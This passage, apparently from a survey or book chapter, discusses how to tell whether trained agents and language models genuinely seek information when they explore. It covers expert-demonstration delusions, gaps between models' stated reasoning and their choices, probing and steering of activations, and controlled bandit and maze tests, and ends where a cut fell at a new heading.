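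Starting without any history is a better test, because the agent has to find out for itself what the task requires. In eight of ten groups of unseen tasks, the model did about as well this way as with expert examples. It did worse in the other two, which involved handling objects with robot arms and hands. The eight groups may have required little exploration, since in several of them the model came close to the expert's level in its first episode on the training tasks. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that exploration at test time remains limited.

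### When an agent treats its own action as evidence

Examples from an expert who knows the answer can cause a more specific failure. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on many such records learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

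Now the model has to choose a box itself, without being given the prize's location. It predicts that the expert would open each box with probability 0.5, so it picks one at random. The record then looks just like one of the expert's, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*: the model treats its own action as evidence about the world, even though it picked that action at random.

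The solution is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, which means that the model updates its belief about where the prize is from the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them. If it then samples a state of the world from this belief and acts as the expert would in that state, it is again doing Thompson sampling.

Ortega and colleagues also give a bandit example with five options. The best option wins with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. The expert knows which is best and plays it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with 0.1. Suppose the model plays option 3 and keeps losing. The table shows the probability the model assigns to option 3 being the best.

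| Losses in a row on option 3 | Own actions treated as evidence | Own actions treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Each loss on option 3 cuts the odds that it is the best, relative to any other option, to a third. But an expert would play option 3 six times as often if it were the best, so a model that treats its own actions as evidence also multiplies those odds by six each time it plays the option. The odds therefore double after every loss. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, this model settled mainly on a wrong option in two, and in one of those it played the same wrong option 19 times. The model that treated its actions as interventions came to favour the best option in all three runs.

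Lee and colleagues' compliance condition rules out this problem. If the actions in the training histories never depend on hidden facts, training doesn't teach the network to treat actions as evidence about those facts. Algorithm distillation mostly avoids the problem too, since the algorithm it copies starts with no knowledge of the task. In some of Laskin and colleagues' tasks, though, 100 copies of the algorithm ran in parallel and shared what they learned, so each copy's actions partly depended on information missing from its own history. The distilled models still learned to explore, so a little hidden information doesn't always prevent a model from doing so.

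Training can also prevent delusion if an expert is available. The model acts, and is then shown the action the expert would have taken in the same situation. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because they don't show what would happen after the model deviates from them.

Language models learn largely from text written by people who knew things the text doesn't mention, so they could be prone to the same error. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* reports behaviour consistent with this. The researchers gave Gemma 2 models histories of random play in which the last action was repeated up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. A tendency to repeat text would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that the smaller model treated the repetitions as evidence.

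### Correct reasons and different choices

A language model can also state a rule for exploring and then not follow it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* measured this in 64 bandits with 50 plays each. The prompt asked Gemma 2 27B to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate the score of each option and act on the result. The researchers assessed the reasoning and the choice separately:

- The reasoning was correct if the option with the highest score in the model's calculation was also the one with the highest true UCB score.
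- The choice was *optimal* if the model picked the option with the highest UCB score.
- The choice was *greedy* if it instead picked the option with the highest UCB score among those it had already tried.
- Any other choice counted as *other*.

The model's reasoning was correct in 87% of cases. Yet after correct reasoning, it made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the optimal choice only 21% of the time. The paper isn't fully consistent about these figures. The share of greedy choices is 64% in its introduction, and judging by a caption, 58% and 21% may be shares of all choices, which would make the shares after correct reasoning 67% and 24%. On any of these readings, the model usually didn't make the choice its own calculation recommended.

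In this paper, the "greedy" choice is the machine with the highest UCB score among those the agent has already tried. Suppose machines A and B have UCB scores of 1.32 and 2.10, as in the earlier example, and the agent has never played a third machine, C. UCB plays C first. The greedy choice by the paper's definition is B, while an ordinary greedy agent would play A, which has the higher win rate. Once the agent has tried every machine, the paper's greedy and optimal choices are the same, so the gap mainly reflects a failure to try new options. In support of this reading, the model's regret came close to UCB's when a program made it try every option once at the start.

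The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the gap. Training a 2-billion-weight model on the rewards from its own choices lowered its regret and, after an initial decline, increased the share of options it tried by 12%. When the history contained at most ten repetitions of an action, the share of choices that went to the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%. The evidence for a narrower gap is less direct than the evidence for more exploration, because the paper measured the gap on the 27-billion-weight model but did most of its training on smaller ones.

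Written reasons aren't necessary for good choices either. The same paper reports training a Gemma model to copy UCB's choices, once with the calculations written out and once without. Both versions had about as little regret as UCB.

*PaperGuide* (2026), which trains small language models to read research papers, includes a similar test with three options. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and chose correctly in 41.6% of those. The trained model reasoned correctly in 16.5% of steps and chose correctly in 50.3% of those. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so correct reasoning helped the untrained model only a little. Its reasoning was also correct less often than a guess would be, so its main problem was producing a usable calculation.

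The gap also appears in tasks that need no exploration. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes three cases in which gpt-oss-20b, moving through a fully visible grid, correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose it. The reports came from separate queries, so the model may not have considered the wall when it moved.

The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose an action immediately. Half of the time, its preferred action had stopped changing by about the midpoint of the reasoning. In nearly all the decisions where the text announced a choice, the preference had settled before the announcement, typically about 500 tokens before. A sentence such as "I'll go right to explore" may therefore come after the choice it appears to explain. But the text does affect the choice, because when the researchers inserted reasoning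 from a different decision, the model's choice followed the inserted text.

### A maze with its left half revealed

Copied exploration can look identical to genuine exploration until the agent already has some of the information the search would provide. Suppose an agent has learned from examples to search for a prize in a grid with four rows and six columns, where it can see what a square contains only by stepping on it. In every example, the searcher started in the top left corner, went down the first column, up the second, and so on to the right. This search is efficient because every move reaches a new square.

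The agent now enters a maze of the same size whose left half is already revealed and empty. An agent that copied the sweep still goes up and down the first three columns. It reaches the first hidden square on move 12 and finds the prize after 17.5 moves on average. An information seeker walks straight along the top row and reaches a hidden square on move 3. It then sweeps the right half and finds the prize after 8.5 moves on average.

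| Maze | Copier: average moves to the prize | Information seeker: average moves to the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing revealed | 12 | 12 |
| Left half revealed and empty | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| Right half revealed and empty | 6 | 6 |
| Left half painted blue, nothing revealed | 12 | 12 |

Revealing the right half doesn't distinguish the two agents, because the copied route happens to start in the half that still needs searching. The blue paint is a control. An agent that also skips the painted half is reacting to the maze's unusual appearance rather than to the information.

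An agent that goes straight to the right half may not be seeking information, since a script that always walks to the nearest hidden square would do the same. The evaluator could then hide every square again and add a sign saying that the prize is never on a green square. The script would search the green squares anyway, while an information seeker that understood the sign would skip them. An agent trained on many mazes with such signs might also skip the green squares out of habit, so each change has to be new to the agent.

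For a DPT, the evaluator can supply the revealed half as a history of visits that yielded no reward. Lee and colleagues ran a related test in a ten-by-ten room with a hidden goal. Given random walks that averaged 1.1 points, DPT scored 61.5. When the goal appeared in the history, DPT went straight to it, so it could use what another search had found. But an agent that knows where the goal is can exploit that knowledge, whereas the half-revealed maze tests whether it can use knowledge of where the goal isn't to direct its search.

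When an agent gets several episodes in the same maze, the earlier ones also reveal part of it to the agent. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between one episode and the next by dividing the number of places the agent visited in both by the number it visited in either. TrMRL, an earlier transformer-based agent, had an overlap of 1.000, so it went over the same ground every time, and it covered 33% of the maze. The paper's own agent, which has a memory designed to carry information between episodes, had an overlap of 0.792 and covered 45%.

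Repeating a route makes sense once it has led to the prize, so overlap is a sign of poor exploration only in episodes before the agent first succeeds. Even in those episodes, the agent may repeat a route because it has forgotten where it has been. In the half-revealed maze, an evaluator can rule out forgetting by keeping the empty squares visible throughout the search. These agents learned from rewards, not examples, so they can't be repeating a route they copied.

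## Evidence from inside the agent

Changing a maze can rule out many explanations of an agent's route, but not those the evaluator has not thought of. If the agent is a neural network, the evaluator can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to action. To settle whether the agent seeks information, an evaluator would have to find the following:

- The activations represent how uncertain the agent is about an option, separately from how good the option looks.
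- Observations change this representation correctly. Many plays of machine B, for example, should reduce the uncertainty about B and leave the uncertainty about A as it was.
- The agent's choices depend on the representation. If the evaluator raises only the represented uncertainty about B, the agent should become more inclined to play B, at least while it can still use the result.

Researchers often look for a representation of a quantity, such as uncertainty, by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts the quantity from the agent's activations. If the probe is accurate on new data, the quantity is *decodable*. Decodability alone is weak evidence that the agent represents the quantity, because a capable probe could also calculate uncertainty from a plain list of past plays and rewards.

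### Comparing a network with an ideal agent

The search is easiest in tasks where researchers can calculate what an ideal agent would believe. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, each with two machines to choose between. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its state, from one step to the next and updates it with every observation. In one prediction task, the network had to predict each toss of a coin with an unknown bias. Every episode lasted 20 steps and used a new coin or pair of machines, so the network had to learn about them within the episode.

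The ideal Bayesian agent needs only a short state for these tasks. With two machines that either win or lose, it needs four numbers, the wins and losses on each. It chooses the machine with the highest Gittins index, discounting future rewards by 5% per step. The trained networks made almost the same predictions as the ideal agent and earned almost the same reward in the bandit tasks.

To find out whether the two kinds of agent also work alike inside, Mikulik and colleagues compared their states:

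1. They gave both agents the same input. In the bandits, the trained network played, and the ideal agent received the network's actions and rewards as its own history.
2. They reduced the network's state, which has 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, to the two to four directions in which it varied most. This matched the size of the ideal agent's state.
3. They trained a separate network on 500 episodes to translate one agent's states into the other's.
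4. On 500 new episodes, they measured the *state dissimilarity*, which is the mean squared difference between the translated state and the receiving agent's real state.
5. They put the translated state into the receiving agent and compared its output with the original agent's. This gives the *output dissimilarity*, measured by predictions in the prediction tasks and by reward in the bandits.

When Mikulik and colleagues translated the trained networks' states into the ideal agent's, both dissimilarity scores were low in almost all tasks. In the other direction, the output dissimilarity was sometimes considerable. They think this is because the networks store more information than they need. With coin flips, for example, only the counts matter, so the ideal agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads. A network may be in a different state after each sequence.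 A translator can map both states onto the ideal agent's single state, but it can't tell from that state which of the two the network was in.

Untrained networks with random weights served as a control. In the bandits, their state dissimilarity was often about as low as that of trained networks, probably because of a *reservoir effect*, in which a large random network ends up in a different state after almost every history. For example, twenty coin tosses can produce 1,048,576 different sequences but only 21 possible counts of heads. If each sequence leaves the network in a different state, a flexible translator can compute the count from that state, even if the network doesn't. In the bandits, a few directions captured 94–98% of the variation in a network's state before training and 90–97% after, so this concentration isn't a sign of learning either.

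Low output dissimilarity is harder to get without training, because the network's choices have to match the ideal agent's. But when the network's state is translated into the ideal agent's, the ideal agent supplies the decision rule. A low score therefore shows that the network's state contains the necessary information and that its behaviour is nearly ideal, but not that the network uses that information to choose its actions.

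The opposite translation comes closer to testing this, because the network has to act on a state built from the ideal agent's beliefs. Mikulik and colleagues set the main directions to their translated values and all the others to their averages. The network's output didn't always stay about the same, as it should have if its choices depended only on the main directions. The network may use details outside those directions, or the artificial state may be unlike any it normally reaches.

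### Uncertainty and empowerment in a language model

Most tasks for language models have no ideal agent to compare with, so researchers choose the quantities to look for. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, used the game Little Alchemy 2, in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average, compared with 25 for Llama 3.1 70B, 35 for GPT-4o and 177 for o1, an early reasoning model.

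Pan and colleagues used a regression to predict whether a player would pick each available element. One predictor was the element's uncertainty, defined as

uncertainty = √( log T / (t + 1) )

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is how often the player has used the element. The other main predictor was its empowerment, which here means how many further elements it can help create. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one.

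Empowerment had almost no influence on the choices of most language models, but it influenced o1's choices more than people's. Higher temperatures increased the weight of uncertainty but did not change the weight of empowerment. The increase could come partly from randomness. A model that habitually reuses the same elements gets a low or negative weight for uncertainty, and random picks would raise that weight even if the model were not seeking information about the elements it had neglected.

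Pan and colleagues then used *sparse autoencoders* to look for both quantities inside two Llama models. These networks learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a set of hidden units. Training penalises them for using many units at once, so each unit may come to represent one recognisable feature. Pan and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the activations for the available elements, then found the units most closely related to uncertainty, to empowerment and to whether the model chose the element. The table shows the layers where each relation was strongest.

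| Model | Uncertainty | Choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) | 2 | 1 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 7 | 15 | 22 |

In the larger model, the strongest correlation between a single unit and uncertainty was 0.73, and the strongest for empowerment was 0.55. Both values are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best result from many layers of 8,192 units. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model may decide before it has processed empowerment, which would explain why it "thinks too fast".

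The layers don't establish this order of events. A unit in layer 1 can predict the choice without being part of a decision. For example, if the model tends to reuse elements that appear often in its history, any unit that responds to those elements will predict what the model picks next. The layer with the strongest correlation also isn't necessarily the first to contain a quantity or the last to use it.

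The paper's own intervention is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that the model has already made its decision by layer 72. Setting the empowerment unit in that layer to zero made empowerment influence the 70-billion-parameter model's choices even less, which could not have happened if the decision had already been made. The same intervention had little effect in the smaller model.

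Setting the uncertainty unit to zero had more drastic effects. The larger model made mostly invalid moves, leaving too few valid ones for the regression. In the smaller model, uncertainty influenced choices much less, but performance also dropped sharply. The unit clearly affects play, but this may be because the model uses it to read the game's history in general. To connect the unit to exploration, an intervention would have to change which elements the model tries while leaving it able to play.

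The reasoning models' better results fit the idea that the other models decide too early. Written reasoning lets a model feed conclusions from its late layers back into its early ones as text. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, discovered about as many elements as people did. Pan and colleagues describe its reasoning as long and repetitive, and GPT-4o's as quick and thin. However, telling GPT-4o to reason step by step and try new combinations did not significantly improve its score. The reasoning models were also trained differently, so extra time to think may not explain their better results.

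### What a foraging agent remembers

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied recurrent agents that had to survive in a 96 × 96 grid. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It must find water, avoid predators and eat cows, which live in patches that run out and later recover. The program generates a new arena for each episode, and the agent earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half.

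The behavioural measures included the entropy of the agent's positions, its distance from the start and its returns to earlier patches. In a new arena, the agent first walked in widening loops around its starting point, then went back to known patches by direct routes. It kept visiting new places, and most successful agents had covered most of the arena by the end.

A regression then related the agent's choice of patch, taken 50 steps before each meal, to its earlier experience there. The agent preferred patches where it had seen more cows and met fewer predators, and patches it had visited more recently. It also preferred patches where its estimates of its own position, which it had to output at every step, had been less accurate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as a response to uncertainty. But the error is the distance between the estimate and the true position, which the agent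 didn't know, so the error can be large even when the agent isn't uncertain. Uncertainty about position also differs from uncertainty about how much food a patch contains.

To find out what the network remembered, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the agent's movement between the present and an earlier or later step. For up to 50–100 steps into the past or future, the probe did better than a baseline based on average movement, and it worked across different arenas. They see its predictions of later positions as evidence of planning.

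A network could pass this test without planning, just by representing its current position. An agent on column 90 of 96 can move at most six squares further east but 89 squares west, so a probe could partly predict where the agent will go from its column alone. A habit of returning to the start would also make the agent's future position easier to predict. A stronger test would compare agents in the same place with the same recent path but different destinations.

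Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained the agent explicitly to estimate its position. When they removed this training goal, the probe did no better than the baseline. The agent's performance also fell in large arenas, though not in small ones, which suggests that position information helped it navigate. But removing a training goal produces a different network, so the comparison doesn't show that the original agent used its position to choose a patch.

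### Decodable and used

A probe can also depend on details that happen to be true of its training tasks. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the last layer of a Qwen model to identify how actions affected a system. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.958 on familiar systems to 0.583 when the effects came after a different delay. An evaluator who finds a probe for uncertainty in one bandit would therefore have to test it in others.

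Changing the activations and observing the agent's choices gives more direct evidence than probing that the agent uses the information. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tried both methods at the same place in gpt-oss-20b, in its fully visible grid. A probe predicted how strongly the model currently favoured one action over the others with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular action to the activations made the model switch to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Even replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's action in only 20.8% of cases.

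Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. Adding a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct switched its preference in every case where the action it eventually took had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. Adding a neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases.

The paper notes that the failed edits don't prove that the model doesn't use the information, since a better edit might have worked. In addition, the edits tried to change what the model decided, while the probe measured how decided it was.

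The same paper shows that information can become harder to decode while choices improve. A probe identified the agent's exact square in 34.8% of cases at the end of the prompt and 13.1% at the end of the reasoning. Yet the model's actions after reasoning fitted its estimated beliefs and preferences better. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses its information.

### Making a model more exploratory

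In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) describe an intervention that does change exploratory behaviour. They had the language model Mixtral-8x7B choose repeatedly between two buttons with noisy rewards. It soon settled on one button, even when both had the same average reward. At each step, they sampled 25 answers to estimate the entropy of the model's choice and recorded its activations. They subtracted each run's average activations from those at each step, then combined the differences into one vector, giving more weight to steps with high entropy.

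Adding this vector to a middle layer made the model's choices much more varied. Raising the temperature had almost no such effect, even at settings where the model stopped giving valid answers. A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order also had no effect, so the added variety did not come merely from disturbing the layer. The original vector still worked when the prompt described slot machines instead of buttons. It also made words such as "uncertainty" and "volatility" more common in the model's written reasoning.

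Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly represents uncertainty about its decisions. Uncertainty about decisions is different from uncertainty about the buttons. Suppose both buttons have the same average, but the model has pressed one eight times and the other twice. An agent that seeks information might press the less-known button with probability 0.9, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. Choosing at random gives the maximum, 0.69 nats. The vector is designed to raise entropy, so here it could push an information-seeking agent towards random choice.

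The vector may also partly represent time. Entropy fell quickly during the runs, so the most heavily weighted steps were mostly early. An evaluator could separate these possibilities by adding the vector to histories of equal length in which one button is better known than the other. If the vector represents uncertainty about the buttons, the model's preference should shift towards the less-known one.

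Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, instead changed the model's apparent expectation of success. They used 300 scripted conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion and learns after each attempt whether it succeeded. They compared Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the words that satisfy the criterion, in a paragraph written after the player has worked it out. The average difference gave a direction in the activations.

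Pushing the model along this direction on competition mathematics problems made it less likely to backtrack using phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually". Pushing it the other way made it backtrack more often and report less confidence that its answer would be correct. Dropping an unpromising approach is useful in a search, but an agent can do it without valuing information. A greedy agent, for example, switches machines when its current one starts to look worse than the other.

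The direction also tracks things other than the real chance of success. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, then asked them to use it in names in code. The models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did when pushed towards high expected success, although the word had nothing to do with the task.

Some models' activations may contain alternatives that the final output leaves out. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* reports that reasoning models often become overconfident in their first choice, while predictions from their intermediate layers still include other options. Its method also uses those predictions to generate the answer, without further training. The extra variety could still be imitated exploration.

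### Exploring without an uncertainty variable

An evaluator may also find no representation of uncertainty in an agent that explores well. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that an ordinary recurrent state does not specify where uncertainty is represented. It proposes a network with separate parts for the agent's estimate and its uncertainty, and bases the agent's actions on both. An evaluator would then know where to look, but would still have to check that the second part tracks uncertainty, because the network might learn to use it for something else.

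Bootstrapped DQN, which did well in deep sea, keeps several estimates of each action's value instead of having such a part. Suppose three estimates for an action are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their spread represents the agent's uncertainty, and the agent sometimes tries the action because one estimate is high.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so it can't in general measure how much an agent's estimates disagree. The estimates 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 disagree as much as 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, so the probe should give the same result for both. It must then also give that result for their average, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, even though those three estimates agree completely. The probe would therefore fail even though this disagreement makes the agent explore.

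A simpler agent might store only which machine to play in each situation. In the earlier task, where machine A pays 0.55 and machine B is untried, a program could follow four fixed rules: play A if there is only one pull in total, start with B if there are two, stay with B after a win, and switch to A after a loss. It would make the same choices as the ideal Bayesian agent without representing any uncertainty about B. But if A paid 0.60, the program would still start with B, even though that would earn only 1.13 on average and playing A twice would earn 1.20.

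## What a test of a trained agent can show

The program with four fixed rules matches the ideal Bayesian agent when machine A pays 0.55 and no more than two pulls remain. An evaluator who tested it only under those conditions would have no reason to doubt that it explores, and longer tests have the same weakness.

### Why a record of choices is not enough

The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a choice is exploratory depends on what the agent is uncertain about and what it is trying to achieve.
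2. An evaluator who only watches the agent sees its observations, choices and rewards.
3. A lookup table, which lists a choice for every possible history, could have produced any finite record of these.
4. A lookup table is not uncertain about anything and does not try to learn.
5. So a record of choices cannot prove by itself that an agent explores.

The third premise has a well-known precedent in the philosophy of mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation short enough to type in an hour. At each turn, it finds the stored conversations that begin like the current one, picks one and types its next sentence. The machine could hold an hour-long conversation with anyone, but Block denies that it is intelligent because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

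*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a finite rulebook that can answer every multiplication problem must contain a method, because a list of all the answers would be infinite. But a bandit task has a fixed length. If there are two machines and each pull either wins or loses, a table that ignores the order of past results needs only 292,825 entries to cover every decision in fifty pulls.

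The fourth premise is more open to dispute. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the fault in his machine is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Someone with a similar view of exploration could say that a table with the right choice for every history does explore. This would not help the evaluator much, because forty runs of fifty pulls reveal at most 2,000 of the 292,825 entries, and the rest could be wrong.

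Even the complete table would not show what the agent is aiming for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that knowing a policy perfectly is not enough to work out the reward function behind it or the planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. Suppose an agent tries machine B first. It may want points and plan ahead to get them. Or it may be greedy, with a private reward of 1 for doing exactly what its policy does and 0 for anything else, in which case it is exploiting. Both explanations fit every choice the agent could make. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because contrived explanations like the second are among the simplest.

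They conclude that an observer has to assume something about the reward or the planner that cannot be inferred from behaviour. For a trained agent, the natural assumption is that it pursues the reward it received in training. This assumption seems a reasonable basis for measuring exploration.

Even under assumptions of this kind, one record of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to predict what it will do after its environment changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) suppose that an agent maximises a known reward and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it is observed. Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments whose results also depend on blood pressure. They construct two internal models that agree on everything the observer has seen. If another drug fixes every patient's blood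 pressure at one level, the first model predicts success rates of 20% and 80% for the two treatments, while the second predicts 80% and 40%. The observer can't tell which treatment the system would choose until someone makes the change.

### Changing the task

Changing the task can separate explanations that fit an agent's original behavior equally well. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues tested two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. The floor was sand when the reward was on the left and grass when it was on the right. Both agents found the reward almost every time. The researchers then placed the reward independently of the floor type. When the reward was on the left, one agent still went left with probability 0.996, but the other, which had been following the floor type, did so with probability only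 0.536.

They list rival explanations of a behaviour and look for manipulations for which those explanations predict different results. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, put the same idea in terms of scores. If two agents can have the same score but differ in a property, such as their strategy, the score does not identify that property. To identify it, a behavioural test has to give different results for those two agents.

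A program close to a lookup table has done well on a standard benchmark. Early versions of the software for testing agents on Atari games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, a program that stores the sequences it has tried and repeats the best one, with an occasional random action to look for something better. On the game *Asterix* it averaged 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN. The researchers then repeated the experiment with "sticky actions", which replace the agent's new action with its previous one a quarter of the time. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN still scored 3,123.

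The change made it very unlikely that DQN was replaying a memorised sequence, but it did not show whether DQN ever acted in order to learn, since an agent can respond to the screen without seeking information.

### Five changes to one bandit task

When an agent appears to explore, the rival explanations are the kinds of imitated exploration described earlier. Suppose each win earns one point, and an agent has played machine A often enough to establish that its win rate is 0.55. The agent has never played machine B, whose win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it has ten pulls left. It plays B. An ideal agent would also play B, and would average 6.09 points over the ten pulls, compared with 5.50 for always playing A.

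Four explanations could account for this choice:

- Noise: the agent prefers the machine with the higher estimate, but random sampling makes it pick the other one 40% of the time.
- Novelty bonus: it adds a large bonus to any machine it has never played.
- Copied sweep: it goes through the machines in a fixed order by name and has reached B.
- Information seeking: it plays B because the result could improve its later choices.

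The evaluator can restore the same history and change one thing at a time:

- Shorten the horizon from ten pulls to one.
- Make B uninformative by hiding all its results until the end of the game. The points still count.
- Reveal B's value by telling the agent that B pays exactly 0.50. This equals the agent's estimate, so B looks neither better nor worse than before.
- Relabel the machines by swapping their names, in the history as well as in the current choice.
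- Switch off sampling noise, so that the agent always takes its most probable action.

The table gives the probability that the agent plays the untried machine next, whatever its name.

| Explanation | No change | One pull left | Results hidden | Value revealed | Names swapped | Noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Novelty bonus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
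| Copied sweep | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Information seeking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noise is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. If the agent plays B in ten runs out of ten, noise would produce that result about once in 10,000 sets of ten runs, and the evaluator can check conclusively by switching off the sampling. Swapping the names exposes the sweep unless it goes by position on the screen, so the evaluator should swap the positions too.

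Novelty seeking is a serious alternative explanation for exploration, at least in people. *Novelty is not surprise* found that it explained people's choices in a multi-step task better than random exploration or a search for surprising outcomes. A novelty seeker heads for rarely visited states even when it knows how to get there. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, people kept returning to a stochastic part of the environment even when they had no prospect of a better reward there, though less often than when they hoped to find one. A trained agent's behavior could have a similar mix of causes. If it played B in 90% of runs at first and in 40% after learning B's value, the drop would be evidence that it is sensitive to information, but the remaining 40% would still need another explanation.

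Three of the changes have the same effect on every row of the table, so an evaluator might be tempted to make only one of them. They come apart for other rivals:

| Explanation | No change | One pull left | Results hidden | Value revealed | Names swapped | Noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for uncertainty about the win rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule: try any untried machine unless this is the last pull | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
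| Thompson sampling | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

An agent with the uncertainty bonus stops playing B once it knows B's value, as an information seeker would. *Learning the value of information and reward over time* calls this agent's behavior "uncertainty preference" and separates it from directed exploration, because the agent prefers the less-known option even when it can't use the information later. Shortening the horizon, as in the Horizon Task, distinguishes the two. The second agent in this table passes that test by following a simple rule about the last pull, but hiding B's results shows that it isn't seeking information.

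A critic could always propose another rival explanation. The agent might be following the rule "try any untried machine unless this is the last pull, its results are hidden or its value is known", which would match information seeking in every column. To tell the two apart, the evaluator could raise A's win rate to 0.80. With ten pulls left, B is then no longer worth trying, and playing it once loses 0.30 points on average. With a hundred pulls left, B is worth trying again. The rule would play B in both cases, while an information seeker would play it only with a hundred pulls left. However, a critic could write a longer rule that covers this case too.

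At the end of the test, the evaluator can claim that information seeking predicts the agent's choices under every change tried, and that each of the listed rival explanations fails under at least one. This doesn't prove that the agent explores, but it can be strong evidence. A rival rule needs another exception for each new change, and at some point it does most of what a calculation of the value of information would do. The most useful changes are those the agent's developers could not have anticipated, because nobody can have written or trained in an exception for them.

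Evidence from inside the agent could in principle rule out a stored table directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) ranks evidence that a model causally uses some information above evidence from behaviour or decoding, and finds little such causal evidence for agents built on language models. Decoding an uncertainty estimate from the agent would not be enough, since the agent may not use that estimate.

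An agent that keeps playing B after being told its value may have ignored the sentence. The evaluator can check this by offering two untried machines and stating that one pays 0.30 and the other 0.70. If the agent plays for points and takes the statement into account, it should pick the second. The evaluator can also replace the sentence about B's value with a neutral one of the same length, such as one about B's colour, to see whether any extra text changes the agent's choice.

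### Noise-free and untrained controls

An agent may explore during training only because the training program adds noise, so the evaluator needs to know whether that noise is still on during the test. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* points out that an agent could spend all of its training gathering information and then only exploit in the test. It also notes that many published Atari scores come from agents that kept making epsilon-greedy random moves during evaluation, because this often scored better than acting purely greedily. Running the same agent with the noise on and off shows how much of the variety in its behavior comes from the noise.

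The noise-free agent needs its own control, because a network can move an agent around a lot before it has learned anything. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, studied a point that moves at each step by whatever amount a randomly initialised network outputs for its current position. With one fixed network, the point starts off in a nearly straight line. A fixed network doesn't produce much variety, because the point takes the same path again if it returns to the start. Drawing a new random network at every step makes the point wander, and it sometimes ends up very far away.

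Adamczyk also put a wall with a narrow gap in the way. The straight paths often missed the gap, and the wandering ones got through only slowly. Using one network for the first steps and then drawing a new one at every step worked better than either. None of the networks had been trained, though an observer might take the result for a sensible strategy of travelling first and searching afterwards.

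This toy model doesn't predict how far an untrained network will spread in a real maze. The evaluator has to measure that, using several untrained copies with the same architecture and noise settings. If a trained agent covers 60% of a maze and the untrained copies cover 55%, training accounts for little of the coverage. For a language model trained on bandits, the same model before that training is a more useful control.

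### How many runs

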